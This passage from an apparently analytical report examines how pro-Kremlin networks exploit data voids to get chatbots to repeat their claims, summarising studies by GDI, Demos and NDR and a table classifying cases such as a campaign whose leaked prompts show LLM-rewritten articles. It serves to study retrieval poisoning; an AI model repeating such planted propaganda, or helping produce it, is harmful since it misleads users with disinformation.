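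Results from 2026 also vary with the questions. Journalists at the German broadcaster NDR found that chatbots cited the network for only 2 of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 percent of 128 answers. GDI chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, known as data voids, so its figure is closer to a worst case than to what most users see. It shows that newer models can still be misled on such subjects.

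The British think tank Demos studied a different source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organisation. Lasi.lv's *Pētījums* reports that Demos asked five models about 50 of the foundation's narratives in English, French and German. Of the answers, 52 percent rejected the claims, 16.6 percent used the foundation's material in a way that could spread propaganda, and 30.9 percent discussed the subject without disclosing where the information came from. OpenAI responded that the model Demos had tested was available only to developers and was no longer in use.

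### Who or what wrote the text?

The Pravda network doesn't fit any of the four generation settings well. NewsGuard told Axios that the network republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of writing its own (*Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025), so its large volume of articles is not evidence that a language model produced them.

The evidence of machine authorship is better for another influence campaign. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) reports leftover prompt instructions in articles on 50 of 84 websites. One leaked checklist recorded that the model had extracted the main text of an article and added positive statements about Vladimir Putin. This resembles Revise, because the model starts from an existing article and changes its message. The leaks are evidence of how the campaign produced its text, but they don't show that any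 AI search service repeated it.

| Case | Closest setting | Language model as author | What the actor knew about the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC test | CtrlGen | No | That chatbots might repeat a web page |
| Posts by Liu and colleagues | CtrlGen, about mostly invented subjects | Yes, with human editing | Which sites each service cited |
| Simulated comments | CtrlGen, shortened and added to a real page | Yes | Which pages the agents retrieved |
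| False support numbers | CtrlGen | Not established | No inside knowledge established |
| Pravda network | None; republishes existing material | Not established | No inside knowledge established |
| Foundation to Battle Injustice | CtrlGen, loosely | Not established | No inside knowledge established |
| Campaign with leaked prompts | Revise | Strong evidence on 50 of 84 sites | Not established |
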